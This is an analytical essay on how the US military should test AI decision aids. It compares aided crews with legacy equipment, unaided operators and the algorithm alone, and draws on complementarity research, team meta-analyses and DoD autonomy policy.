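With a fixed requirement, testers need only the new system and a way to measure it. US programmes typically set a minimum value, called the threshold, and a more ambitious one, called the objective, for an important characteristic. A fixed score is also easier to write into a contract, because the developer knows the target in advance and passing doesn't depend on how well another unit performs on the day.

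A system can meet its requirement and still be worse than the equipment it replaces. Suppose officials require crews to find 80 percent of the vehicles in drone footage, and an aided crew passes by finding 85 percent. If the trial footage was unusually clear, a crew with the old software might have found 92 percent, and the unit would lose 7 percentage points by switching.

The reverse can happen on hazy footage. If a crew with the legacy equipment finds 60 percent of the vehicles and the aided crew finds 72 percent, the aid fails the requirement even though the crew using it finds a fifth more vehicles. Refusing to field it would leave the unit with the worse system. In both cases the requirement is misleading because officials wrote it for other conditions, whereas a side-by-side trial tests both crews in the same haze or sunshine.

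Requirements can also leave out something important. DOT&E reported that in March 2022 an IVAS prototype achieved its required average time between failures that stop the whole system. About three months later, the next version performed worse than the old equipment. That version was also less reliable than the March prototype, which may explain part of the result. But the requirement concerned breakdowns, and a headset that never breaks down can still make a soldier slower to fire. Likewise, even if the sensors had met every requirement in the 2024 assessment, the Army would not have known whether a squad fought better with them than with its current goggles.

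One strong argument for fixed requirements, however, is that the old equipment may not be good enough. Suppose a ship's crew needs 30 seconds' warning to defeat an incoming missile. If the old system gives 12 seconds and the new one gives 20, the new system is clearly better, but the missile still hits. The required warning time depends on the missile, and an improvement that falls short of it may be worth very little. Beating the old equipment may also not be enough when the crew must meet a minimum standard for avoiding attacks on friendly troops.

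This is why the test office's older guidance seems right to call for both checks. If an aid meets its requirement but performs worse than the old kit, officials should look for what the requirement left out. If it outperforms the old kit but misses the requirement, they might field it as a stopgap while the developer keeps working, provided the shortfall doesn't make it useless or dangerous. Officials with only one of the two results can't tell these situations apart.

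### Objections to the legacy baseline

One objection is that users know the old equipment better. The Army made this point when it rejected the DoD inspector general's call for a minimum level of user acceptance for its headset. Its acquisition chief argued that soldiers' acceptance depends on fatigue, weather, experience, bias and familiarity with the old system, and noted that soldiers were at first unenthusiastic about night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses. The inspector general agreed that there was a tension between acceptance and opportunity, but replied that a set level would still let officials know whether troops accepted the headset, wanted it and could function effectively with it.

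The Army's point is a good reason not to let a survey decide the matter alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss hits, times and completed missions. Familiarity affects those scores too, but testers can address much of its effect through training. Suppose a crew with the legacy equipment finds 78 percent of vehicles, and a crew with the new aid finds 74 percent after one week's training and 84 percent after six. The aid would fail a trial held after one week and pass one held after six. Testers should therefore give the crew as much training as units will really get and, if they can, test it again later to see whether its score is still rising. If units will get only one week, the early failure is a valid warning about their first months with the aid. More training is also unlikely to overcome the problems caused by a narrow field of view or a heavy helmet.

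A related objection is that the unit has built its tactics around the old equipment. A crew that uses a new aid in the old way may gain little from it, just as a unit with its first radios would if it kept sending messengers. Testers can address this by keeping the mission the same and letting the crew change its methods. The crew needs time before the trial to work out new procedures, and testers should let both crews use the best tactics they know.

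Crew size is harder to match because the main benefit of an aid may be that it needs fewer people. The test office wanted friendly forces of similar size and organisation in both trials, but if two operators now watch each video feed and the aid would allow one, a trial with two people in both conditions would miss the saving. Testers could compare the crews as the force intends to field them, one aided operator against two with the old equipment, and report the difference in staffing beside the result. They could add a run with two aided operators to measure how much performance the smaller crew loses. DOT&E advised testers to seek common conditions but did not demand identical ones, so a deliberate, recorded difference in crew size seems compatible with its guidance.

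Some aids, such as a program that drafts complete battle plans, do a task that no earlier machine did. But staff officers already draft such plans with maps, spreadsheets and telephones, so they are the legacy-equipped crew. The Army faced a similar problem in the 1990s with Task Force XXI, an experiment with digitally networked units. It used three rotations at its National Training Center, where units fight large mock battles, to establish how a normal unit performed. If a force currently has no way of doing the task, testers have to fall back on a fixed requirement or on the unaided operator.

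Finally, side-by-side trials cost more because testers need a second set of equipment, more range time, and either a second unit or more days with the first. In the IVAS demonstration, the old equipment accounted for one of the three 72-hour missions and half of the combinations of range, lighting and equipment. That is a burden on a company of soldiers, but it is small compared with a $1.8 billion programme. The cost is harder to justify for a cheap software aid that changes every month.

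Simulation can bring it down. When the Navy replaced the guidance and control section of a heavyweight torpedo, it connected the real hardware to a simulation, ran the old and new versions through identical scenarios, and checked the simulation with a limited number of trials in the water. DOT&E praised the method for producing a large, well-controlled sample. The method suits many AI aids even better, because testers can play the same recorded video or radar data to crews with the old and new software, as long as no crew sees the same recording twice. A short field trial could then check what a recording leaves out, such as fatigue, bad radio links and an enemy who reacts.

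Staff to run such trials may be scarcer than money. Scanlon reported that, because of staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office, weapon systems reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. An office that short of staff is likely to find a second trial arm easy to drop. It would do better to reserve full comparisons for expensive purchases and for aids whose failure could kill people, and to rely on simulation for routine software updates.

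### What current US guidance requires

DoD's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, in force since December 2024, lists many things to evaluate but specifies no comparator for an AI aid and no margin. In one passage, DoD comes close to setting a fixed requirement when it says that developers may need to retrain the model until it reaches the performance defined in the programme's requirements. That standard applies to the algorithm, and a crew could still do badly with a model that meets it.

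The manual requires test plans to identify how the system's performance is changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. It also requires testers to support a return to an earlier version if problems appear. Both provisions give testers reason to compare the new version with the one in service, but neither makes that comparison a condition for release.

In the companion manual on test plans, from the same month, DoD requires a plan to compare the new system with any related legacy systems, "if applicable", and to mention new features and improvements. The comparison is part of the plan's description of the system, so a programme can comply by writing a paragraph, without including a crew with the old equipment in the trial. Plans must also list the measures and evaluation criteria that the system has to meet before the next decision, and give the sample size and, where appropriate,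 the statistical power of each test. A team could specify a legacy comparator and a margin in those parts of the plan.

The same manual incorporated and cancelled version 3.1 of the test office's guidebook on test plans. That guidebook appears to belong to the series that contained the baseline guidance, so the advice to compare units with new and legacy systems may now be only good practice. A trial could use a legacy-equipped crew as the comparator, or no comparator at all, and still meet the overall instruction's demands for testable requirements, trained operators and realistic conditions.

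DoD's AI guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing, which comes before operational testing and helps engineers improve the design. In the executive summary, DoD emphasises involving testers early, using formal mathematical methods, writing testable requirements and running tests that inform the design and its intended use. The summary sets no comparator or margin for a human-machine team. DoD expects to cover generative AI in future releases.

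Later changes do not appear to have filled the gap. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no revision of the testing instruction or the AI guidebook. It also records that a new process replaced the Pentagon's long-standing system for setting joint requirements in January 2026. That could affect who writes the fixed scores that aids have to reach, but nothing in the log indicates a new rule on comparators.

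The decision therefore falls largely to each programme's working group and whoever approves its test plan. A group that wants a serious comparison with equipment in service should specify the exact model and software version of that equipment, the size of each crew and its hours of training. It should choose the best equipment that units will have when the new aid arrives. In the IVAS demonstration, "current equipment" covered both the PVS-14, a simple night-vision monocular, and a newer binocular device that adds thermal imaging. A headset could well beat the first and lose to the second.

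## The case for requiring the aided crew to beat the algorithm alone

A crew with a new aid can outperform both an unaided operator and a crew using the equipment in service, yet still do worse than the software alone. Suppose crews using the best DASH 3 tool, which scored 97 percent by itself, had produced 80 percent valid plans. The tool would look successful compared with the unaided planners' 48 percent, even though its users would have produced 17 fewer valid plans per 100 than the tool alone.

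If the algorithm alone scores higher than the aided crew, the crew and the software are working together badly. The screen may hide what the operator needs to judge the output, or the operator may be redoing work that the software does better. A developer can often fix such faults, but a trial without an algorithm-alone arm shows only the aided crew's gain over the unaided crew, so nobody has a reason to look for them.

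The algorithm-alone arm usually needs the fewest resources of any arm in the trial. The aided runs already log the software's output, so testers can score it against the same known answers without another crew or another day on the range. This works only if the output doesn't depend on what the crew does, so a planning tool that needs the operator's instructions can't be scored alone.

### How a crew can lower the score

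Early research on decision aids concentrated on people who followed faulty advice. As software has become more accurate, rejecting its correct advice has become more harmful. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that in baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis, people improve when they get advice from an accurate system but remain less accurate than the system alone, because they overrule it when it is right.

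Suppose the software is right in 90 percent of cases and the operator in 75 percent. The operator ignores the software in one case out of five, without knowing which cases the software tends to get wrong. The team's accuracy is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75, or 87 percent, which is lower than the software's alone. Overruling the software improves accuracy only in cases where the operator is more likely to be right than the software, and the operator has to recognise those cases without knowing the answer.

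Telling people how accurate the software is doesn't seem to solve this. In the experiment behind *The effect of known decision support reliability*, researchers told three groups that a system was 100, 90 or 80 percent reliable and told a fourth group nothing. Only the first group systematically followed the system's suggestions. The other three made worse decisions than the system would have made alone.

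In-Mind attributes this partly to responsibility, since people who answer for a decision want to contribute to it. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators may see the job as teamwork, so they follow some of the advice and add their own judgement, usually with poor results. The desire to contribute is probably strong in an armed force, where an operator may face an inquiry over a wrong engagement.

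An operator who accepts everything avoids this loss but takes on all of the software's errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment on spotting medical emergencies in which accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent, but performance collapsed when the algorithm was most wrong. An average over all cases can hide that collapse if the software is seldom wrong. Testers should therefore report the crew's score separately for the cases the software got right and those it got wrong.

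### Complementarity defined, with an example

A rule that required the crew to beat only the algorithm would be easy to pass with bad software. If the software is right 40 percent of the time, an operator who scores 75 percent unaided and 70 percent with the aid passes, even though the aid lowered the operator's score. The usual standard is therefore complementarity, which requires the crew to beat both the algorithm and the unaided operator.

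Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the formal version. Let L be the loss, meaning the total or average error on a set of cases with known answers. The crew achieves complementarity on those cases if

L(aided crew) < min{L(unaided operator), L(algorithm alone)}.

The inequality is strict, so a crew that merely equals the better of the two does not qualify.

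In a hypothetical trial, 100 sonar contacts are each either a submarine or something harmless. The operator alone classifies 70 correctly and the software alone 80. The table groups the contacts by whether the operator, the software, both or neither classified them correctly, then shows how many in each group two hypothetical crews classify correctly with the aid.

| Operator's own answer | Software's answer | Contacts | Crew A correct | Crew B correct |
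|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **83** | **78** |

Crew A achieves complementarity because its error rate of 17 percent is lower than both the unaided operator's 30 percent and the software's 20 percent. Crew B's error rate is 22 percent. It makes errors on 8 fewer contacts than the unaided operator, so it would pass a trial with that comparator, but it makes errors on 2 more contacts than the software alone.

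The crews differ only in how they settle the 34 disagreements. Crew A overruled the software correctly 9 times and wrongly 6 times, so it finished 3 contacts ahead of the software. Crew B did so correctly 6 times and wrongly 8 times. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that this holds generally. Provided that the crew keeps any answer on which the operator and the software agree, it achieves complementarity exactly when two conditions hold:

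- When the crew sides with the operator against the software, the operator is right more often than wrong.
- When the crew sides with the software against the operator, the software is right more often than wrong.

If the software is the more accurate of the two, as it is here, the first condition is enough because meeting it also meets the second.

Crew A's lead could easily be luck. If each of its 15 overrides had an even chance of being correct, 9 or more would be correct about 30 percent of the time. With 1,000 contacts and the same proportions, 90 overrides would be correct and 60 wrong, and a result at least that good would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A trial needs many disagreements between crew and software to show complementarity, so a crew that rarely disagrees with its software must be tested on more contacts.

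The verdict also depends on how much each kind of error counts. In the earlier drone example, the algorithm missed 32 vehicles and logged 112 things that were not vehicles, while the aided crew missed 36 and logged 18. If both kinds of error count equally, the crew does better, with 54 errors to the algorithm's 144. The algorithm does better only if one missed vehicle is as bad as 24 or more false entries. Testers have to set that weight before the trial. They should also score the algorithm at the sensitivity setting where it performs best alone, because developers may set an aid to flag more objects on the assumption that a person will reject the false ones.

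Most formal work covers one person and one AI system, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes before extending the idea to several agents. For a crew of three, "the human alone" could mean the best single member or all three working together without the aid. The full unaided crew is the better baseline for a military trial, since the military does not plan to send the best member out alone.

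### What the meta-analyses found

In experiments that test people alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination has mostly done worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = -0.23).

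The unit is Hedges' g, which lets researchers combine results measured in different ways, such as percent correct and minutes taken. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Because small samples exaggerate the effect, researchers multiply the result by about 1 - 3/(4n - 9), where n is the total number of participants in the two groups. This lowers it by 2 percent when n is 40. If operators' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, g = 0.64 is a gain of nearly 10 points and g = -0.23 is a loss of about 3.5.

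The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, extract the results and update the averages. In the run of October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The pattern was the same:

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
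| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | -0.23 (-0.39 to -0.07) | -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone. This may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, so the figures in the first row could be too high. The second row shows no clear sign of this, but it is slightly biased against the combination, because the better-scoring partner in an experiment may have been partly lucky. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments from the update, the shortfall shrank to -0.20 but remained statistically significant.

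Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update came with a score for the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show whether AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. The 2024 analysis included only experiments with an AI-alone score, so the newer estimate of the shortfall rests on fewer experiments than the old one, 54 against 106. Those 54 may also be unusual in other ways.

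### Who is stronger alone, and who does which part

The averages combine two situations with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed both partners when the human was better alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the combinations performed worse than the AI (g = -0.54), though still much better than the human.

One set of experiments in that analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. On sorting pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 and the two together 90. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI alone 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

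Medical data fit this explanation. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of diagnoses in which clinicians answered first on their own, then gave a final answer after seeing the output of a real or simulated AI system.

| Task | Clinicians alone (% correct) | AI alone (% correct) | Clinicians with AI (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 |
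| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Colitis activity | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 |

The clinicians scored higher with the AI in all seven, so each aid might have passed a trial against unaided clinicians. In only three did they beat whichever partner was better alone, and in those three that was the clinicians. When the AI disagreed with radiologists on the knee scans, they rightly kept their own answer 202 times and wrongly kept it 238 times. Endoscopists assessing the colorectal lesions did so rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Campagner and colleagues call the situation with the knee scans a "dominance trap", in which the AI is clearly stronger and the experts fail to pick out the cases where it is wrong.

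The October 2026 update supports half of this picture. Generative AI helped people much more when it was the stronger partner. But when the human was stronger, the combination did not beat the human by a wide margin, so the encouraging 0.46 from older systems may not hold for newer ones.

The algorithm-alone arm therefore matters most to a military buyer when the software is very good. In that case the aided crew will almost certainly outperform unaided operators, but these experiments suggest it will probably score below the software alone.

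Dividing the work may be a better approach than having a person review every answer. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could be anything from a clear loss to a large gain. In the update, combinations with some division of labour did better against both humans alone and the better partner, which gives the idea more support. A patrol aircraft's crew might let software scan hours of empty sea and spend their time identifying the few objects it flags. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons between studies don't prove cause and effect, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other respects.

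Some designs do achieve complementarity. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people managing stock with recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm, a language model using the same algorithm, and people making the final decision after the language model. The third arm scored 0.534, about 10 percent above the better of the other two (0.484), and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

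The software can also help by showing when it is unsure. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for the accuracy of a person who makes the best possible use of an AI system's confidence scores. For example, suppose an operator is right 70 percent of the time. Program X is right 78 percent of the time, but it gives a correct answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 64 percent of the time. Program Y is right only 70 percent of the time but did so in 92 percent of such comparisons. By the formula, the operator reaches 79 percent accuracy with X and 84 percent with Y. A buyer who compared only the programs' own accuracy would pick X and get the less accurate team. Their experiment, in which 110 people judged coloured dots, confirmed that better confidence signals improved decisions and that a less accurate program could lead to better ones.

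### How far this carries over to military crews

The two meta-analyses cover different kinds of software, and neither matches current military aids well. The update includes only generative AI, which DoD's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems currently excludes. A program that draws boxes around vehicles is closer to the systems in the 2024 analysis, but the experiments in that analysis date from mid-2023 or earlier. Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that many of those experiments used simple classifiers, so the averages may not describe work with today's systems.

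Results also vary widely between studies. For the comparison with the better partner, I², the share of variation in results that sampling chance can't explain, was 97.7 percent in the 2024 analysis and 93.8 percent in the update. The average of -0.35 is therefore a weak predictor for any particular aid. It gives testers good reason to suspect a loss, but they have to run the algorithm-alone arm to find out.

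The participants were often students or paid online volunteers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Participants were told the right answers in only 10 of the 74. Measured against the better partner alone, the average team effect was 0.12 in studies with such feedback and -0.17 in studies without it. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no study varied the feedback deliberately. When the AI also explained its output, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without.

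This suggests that a well-trained crew could do better than the averages imply. Military instructors can replay a recording, reveal what each contact was and let operators discover where the software fails. That advantage may fade in service, because a sonar operator may never learn what a faint contact was. A trial held right after such training could therefore overstate how well a crew would perform after months at sea.

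Only a few experiments come close to military tasks. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025), 100 people operating a simulated robot judged the delay in its controls with advice from an AI. Using the more confident answer, whether the person's or the AI's, improved accuracy, but pairing people with an AI whose confidence was unreliable made results worse. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a laboratory task modeled on spotting ships on naval radar. Aids that directed attention were useful, but making the automation more transparent didn't improve performance.

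Some military aids don't give a complete answer that testers could score. The cueing system in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, highlights areas that probably contain a target, and the operator then searches those areas. Testers would have to decide whether a highlighted area counts as a detection, and the algorithm's solo score would depend heavily on that choice.

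Laboratory tasks also lack an enemy. An opponent who learns how the software identifies targets can build decoys that fool it, but a person may notice that a decoy tank has left no tracks. An algorithm that beats the crew on ordinary recordings could do worse than the crew on recordings with decoys, so a trial should include both kinds of recording and report the results separately.

### Objections to complementarity as a standard

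Ferrario, Facchini and Durán do not think complementarity should be the main standard for human-AI teams, and they advise regulators against making it compulsory. Their simplest objection is that complementarity is a relative standard. A crew that classifies 60 percent of contacts correctly passes if the operator and the software each score 55 percent alone, even if 60 percent is useless to the ship. The same rule would reject a crew that scores 90 percent if the software alone scores 91 percent, and no crew could pass if the software were perfect.

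The first of these cases is easy to remedy by adding a fixed requirement, which a comparison with the legacy equipment also needs. The others are harder to remedy. Ferrario and colleagues mention a version with a tolerance, under which a crew passes if it does no worse than the better partner. A crew that sensibly defers to perfect software would then pass, but the crew at 90 percent would still fail unless testers also allowed a small loss.

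They also object that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, on cases with known answers, so it doesn't help an operator decide whether to trust the output on the screen now. That is true, but any comparison of accuracy has the same limitation, including those with the unaided operator and the legacy-equipped crew. Testers can at least arrange to know the answers by using recorded footage or placing the targets themselves. Battle plans are harder to score because they have no single right answer. Judges have to rate them, preferably without knowing whether a crew or a program wrote each one.

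The more serious worry is that the result may not last. Software updates, new surroundings and the operators' learning can change which partner is better at what. Testers can replay the old recordings through each new version of the software within hours, but the software's solo score won't show whether operators still know when to overrule it. Checking that requires new runs with a crew, at least after major updates.

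Complementarity also ignores how large the gain is and what it costs. Ferrario and colleagues suggest measuring both. The gross gain is the better partner's loss minus the crew's loss. The net gain subtracts the cost of the human's work, converted into the same units at a rate that the institution chooses:

net gain = min{L(unaided operator), L(algorithm alone)} - L(aided crew) - λ × cost.

Crew A in the sonar example had a gross gain of 3 contacts per 100. Suppose the navy will accept at most 20 minutes of an operator's time for each extra correct contact, which makes λ equal to 0.05 contacts per minute. If the operator takes 30 seconds on each of the 100 contacts, the total is 50 minutes, equivalent to 2.5 contacts, and the net gain is 0.5. At a minute per contact, the deduction doubles to 5 contacts, and the crew has a net loss of 2 despite achieving complementarity. Setting λ requires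 a judgement about what else the operator could be doing, so officials should set it before they see the results.

The last objection is that the idea lacks a theory, because a pass or fail on complementarity doesn't explain why some teams achieve it and others don't. The work on formal conditions by Campagner and colleagues answers this well. It traces the result to how often the crew rightly and wrongly overrules the software, which testers can count and designers can change. Their spinal X-ray data include a case outside the simple rule. The doctors sometimes abandoned an answer they and the AI had agreed on, which did more harm than good, but they settled disagreements so well that they still finished 9 points ahead of the better of the two working alone. These data illustrate the conditions but don't test what happens when a designer acts on them.

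The developer and the navy can also use those counts to improve the team after a failed trial. If crew B's 8 wrong overrides were mostly on faint contacts at long range, the developer could display the software's record on such contacts, or the navy could train operators to leave them to the software. Avoiding 3 of the 8 would raise the crew's score from 78 correct contacts to 81, one more than the software gets alone.

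## Whether the algorithm alone is a fair rival when a human must decide

Crew B in the sonar example classified 78 contacts correctly, while the software alone classified 80. Training might close that gap, but the navy could close it immediately by removing the operator from the task. If its rules require a person to confirm a submarine before anyone fires a torpedo, the navy can't remove the operator, and people disagree about whether the software's 80 is still a fair standard for the crew.

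One side holds that a comparator must be something the force could field instead. If the navy rejects the aid because the aided crew classified 78 contacts in every 100 correctly and the software alone classified 80, it still can't field the software alone. It goes back to the unaided operator, who classifies 70, and so loses 8 correct classifications in every 100. The usual aim of human-systems integration, the discipline of designing equipment around its operators, supports this view. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives that aim as maximum total system performance at minimum cost of ownership, and the total system here includes the operator.

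Supporters of the comparison reply that it measures how much human involvement improves or worsens performance, whether or not anyone would field the algorithm alone. In the sonar example, the human decision raises accuracy somewhat with crew A and lowers it somewhat with crew B. Officials who insist on a human decision should know which effect it has.

The first argument is a strong case against rejecting an aid because of the software's score, but it doesn't justify leaving that score out of the test report. It also holds only if a rule actually prohibits using the algorithm alone, which testers should check.

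### What US policy requires for weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. DoD may field autonomous weapon systems, which the directive defines as those that can choose and attack targets on their own after activation. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

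Some weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against objects such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises and can stop them
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

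Whether the algorithm alone is a fair rival therefore depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision already selects and engages targets by itself, so its score without human help measures something close to what the navy uses. But if a missile attacks only the target an operator picks, removing the operator would turn it into an autonomous weapon, which would need its own approval but would not be illegal under the directive.

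DoD Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised DoD for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Before a system is fielded, reviewers must verify that the programme has shown that its interfaces, training and doctrine allow human judgment, but the directive sets no score, time limit or comparator for showing this. One reviewer might accept a system that gives its crew two seconds to approve each target, and another might reject it.

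The human may also decide well before the machine acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to evacuate an unconscious soldier. The vehicle, which testers certified for such missions months earlier, then weighs a fast route against others with less risk of detection. A commander could likewise exercise judgment through orders to an armed vehicle. Testers would then have to score whether the machine stays within the commander's intentions, because no later human decision would exist to compare with the algorithm's. The directive already requires weapons to keep engagements within the intended time and area, or else to stop or ask the operator.

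These rules may not last. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. There is also pressure to tighten the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a growing number of states and organisations calling for regulation or a ban, and a Senate panel has approved rules of its own, as reported in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An algorithm that nobody may field alone when a trial begins could be permitted by the time it ends, or the reverse. Testers therefore have another reason to record its score, along with the version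 of the rules they assumed.

### Planning, intelligence and medical aids

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or systems that aren't weapon systems, so it normally excludes programs that draft battle plans, label vehicles in reconnaissance video or sort casualties. The boundary is unclear, though, because a semi-autonomous weapon may include software that cues or prioritises targets. The same vehicle detector could be an intelligence aid on a surveillance drone and part of a weapon system on an armed one. CSIS argues that any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, some targeting software would fall under the stricter rules.

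For other aids, the broadest requirement, from DoD's AI ethical principles, is that personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. A unit could meet it by having a detector log vehicles overnight while everyone sleeps, provided someone is responsible for the log. Individual services may want more. Finney, who commanded the laboratory behind the DASH experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision. His colleague Ohlund distinguished two ways of doing that: a human in the loop helps create the options, while a human on the loop receives a ranked list and makes some final decisions. Results from a trial of one arrangement provide little evidence about the other.

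*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) suggests that leaving the human out may suit situations where regular communication is impossible. For example, if an enemy jams a surveillance drone's radio link, the drone may have to search without a human or not search at all.

In engineering design, where an AI is allowed to decide alone, researchers test the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Selva (2026) describes an early study in which nine engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explored designs for satellite constellations. Engineers working with an AI assistant found better designs than either the engineers or the AI alone, but they learned less about the problem than they did without it. Military planning staffs might likewise produce better plans but learn less, and a score for the finished plan would not measure what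 they learned.

### Reasons for a human that an accuracy score omits

Many people want a human to decide so that somebody is responsible, but that person must have had a real chance to decide otherwise. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A trial can test whether operators have that chance by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and recording how many the operator stops, how long each decision takes, and whether the operator can explain afterwards why a target was legitimate. A later inquiry could name an operator who stopped only one planted error in 20, but that operator would have given civilians little protection. The results would show whether the crew can exercise responsibility, but even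 good results would not prove that it is worth a loss of accuracy, which is a moral and legal judgement.

Rare, serious errors are easier to quantify. If a crew makes no attacks on friendly vehicles in 1,000 ordinary cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so testers have to plant difficult cases. Suppose they include 100 friendly vehicles that look hostile, and the algorithm alone attacks 40 while the aided crew attacks 10. If such vehicles make up 1 in every 1,000 contacts in service, the crew prevents 0.3 attacks on friendly vehicles per 1,000 contacts. If the crew also makes 10 more ordinary errors per 1,000 contacts than the algorithm, keeping the human is worthwhile when one attack on a friendly vehicle is worse than about 33 ordinary errors, and few commanders would doubt that it is. Testers should spread the planted cases thinly, because operators who expect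 a trap every few minutes will be more alert than on a normal shift.

Supporters of human judgment also expect people to cope better than software with conditions missing from the test set. To test this, testers can keep some conditions out of both the software's training data and the crew's preparation, then compare how far each score falls. If the algorithm drops from 84 percent over desert to 60 percent over snow while the aided crew drops from 82 to 72, the result justifies keeping the crew despite its lower score over desert. The unfamiliar conditions should include exhaustion. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) opens the case for human judgment with a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. A trial with rested operators can't show how well they would judge after that many hours of fighting.

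Testing resistance to deception requires an opponent who adapts. The directive requires confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, and its list of causes of failure includes decoys and spoofing as well as human error. A fixed set of decoy pictures tests only the tricks the testers thought of. A better trial would let a team playing the enemy see what fools each arm and change its methods, then score both arms again. The team should also attack the operator, who may be the easier target, for example by triggering so many false alarms that the crew starts to dismiss real ones.

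### A simulation in which only the human's role changes

Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University have simulated many ways of combining a person with an AI system to detect buried bombs. Their work came out of a research challenge sponsored by the US Army's Armaments Center. *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* describes the early version of the simulation, in which a drone scans a stretch of road in one minute. Either software or a human expert judges whether the stretch is clear, which takes the software one minute and the human 30. A ground vehicle then leads troops along the road, which takes 20 minutes per stretch, plus 40 if there is a mine to remove.

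| Who judges the road | Average time (minutes) | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 75.6 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm, with a human who redoes doubtful cases | 101.8 | 0 |
| Human alone | 212 | 0 |

The algorithm-alone row shows what the human contributes. Involving the human adds 26 minutes per crossing and prevents about one mine strike in every four crossings, so avoiding each strike takes roughly 100 extra minutes. The averages already include the time to clear the mine, so the human is worth including if the force would accept a delay of more than 100 minutes to prevent the other harm a strike does. These figures are rough. A chart in the same slides implies 0.22 mines for the algorithm and shows the human alone taking 137 minutes, which would make the saving over the human alone much smaller.

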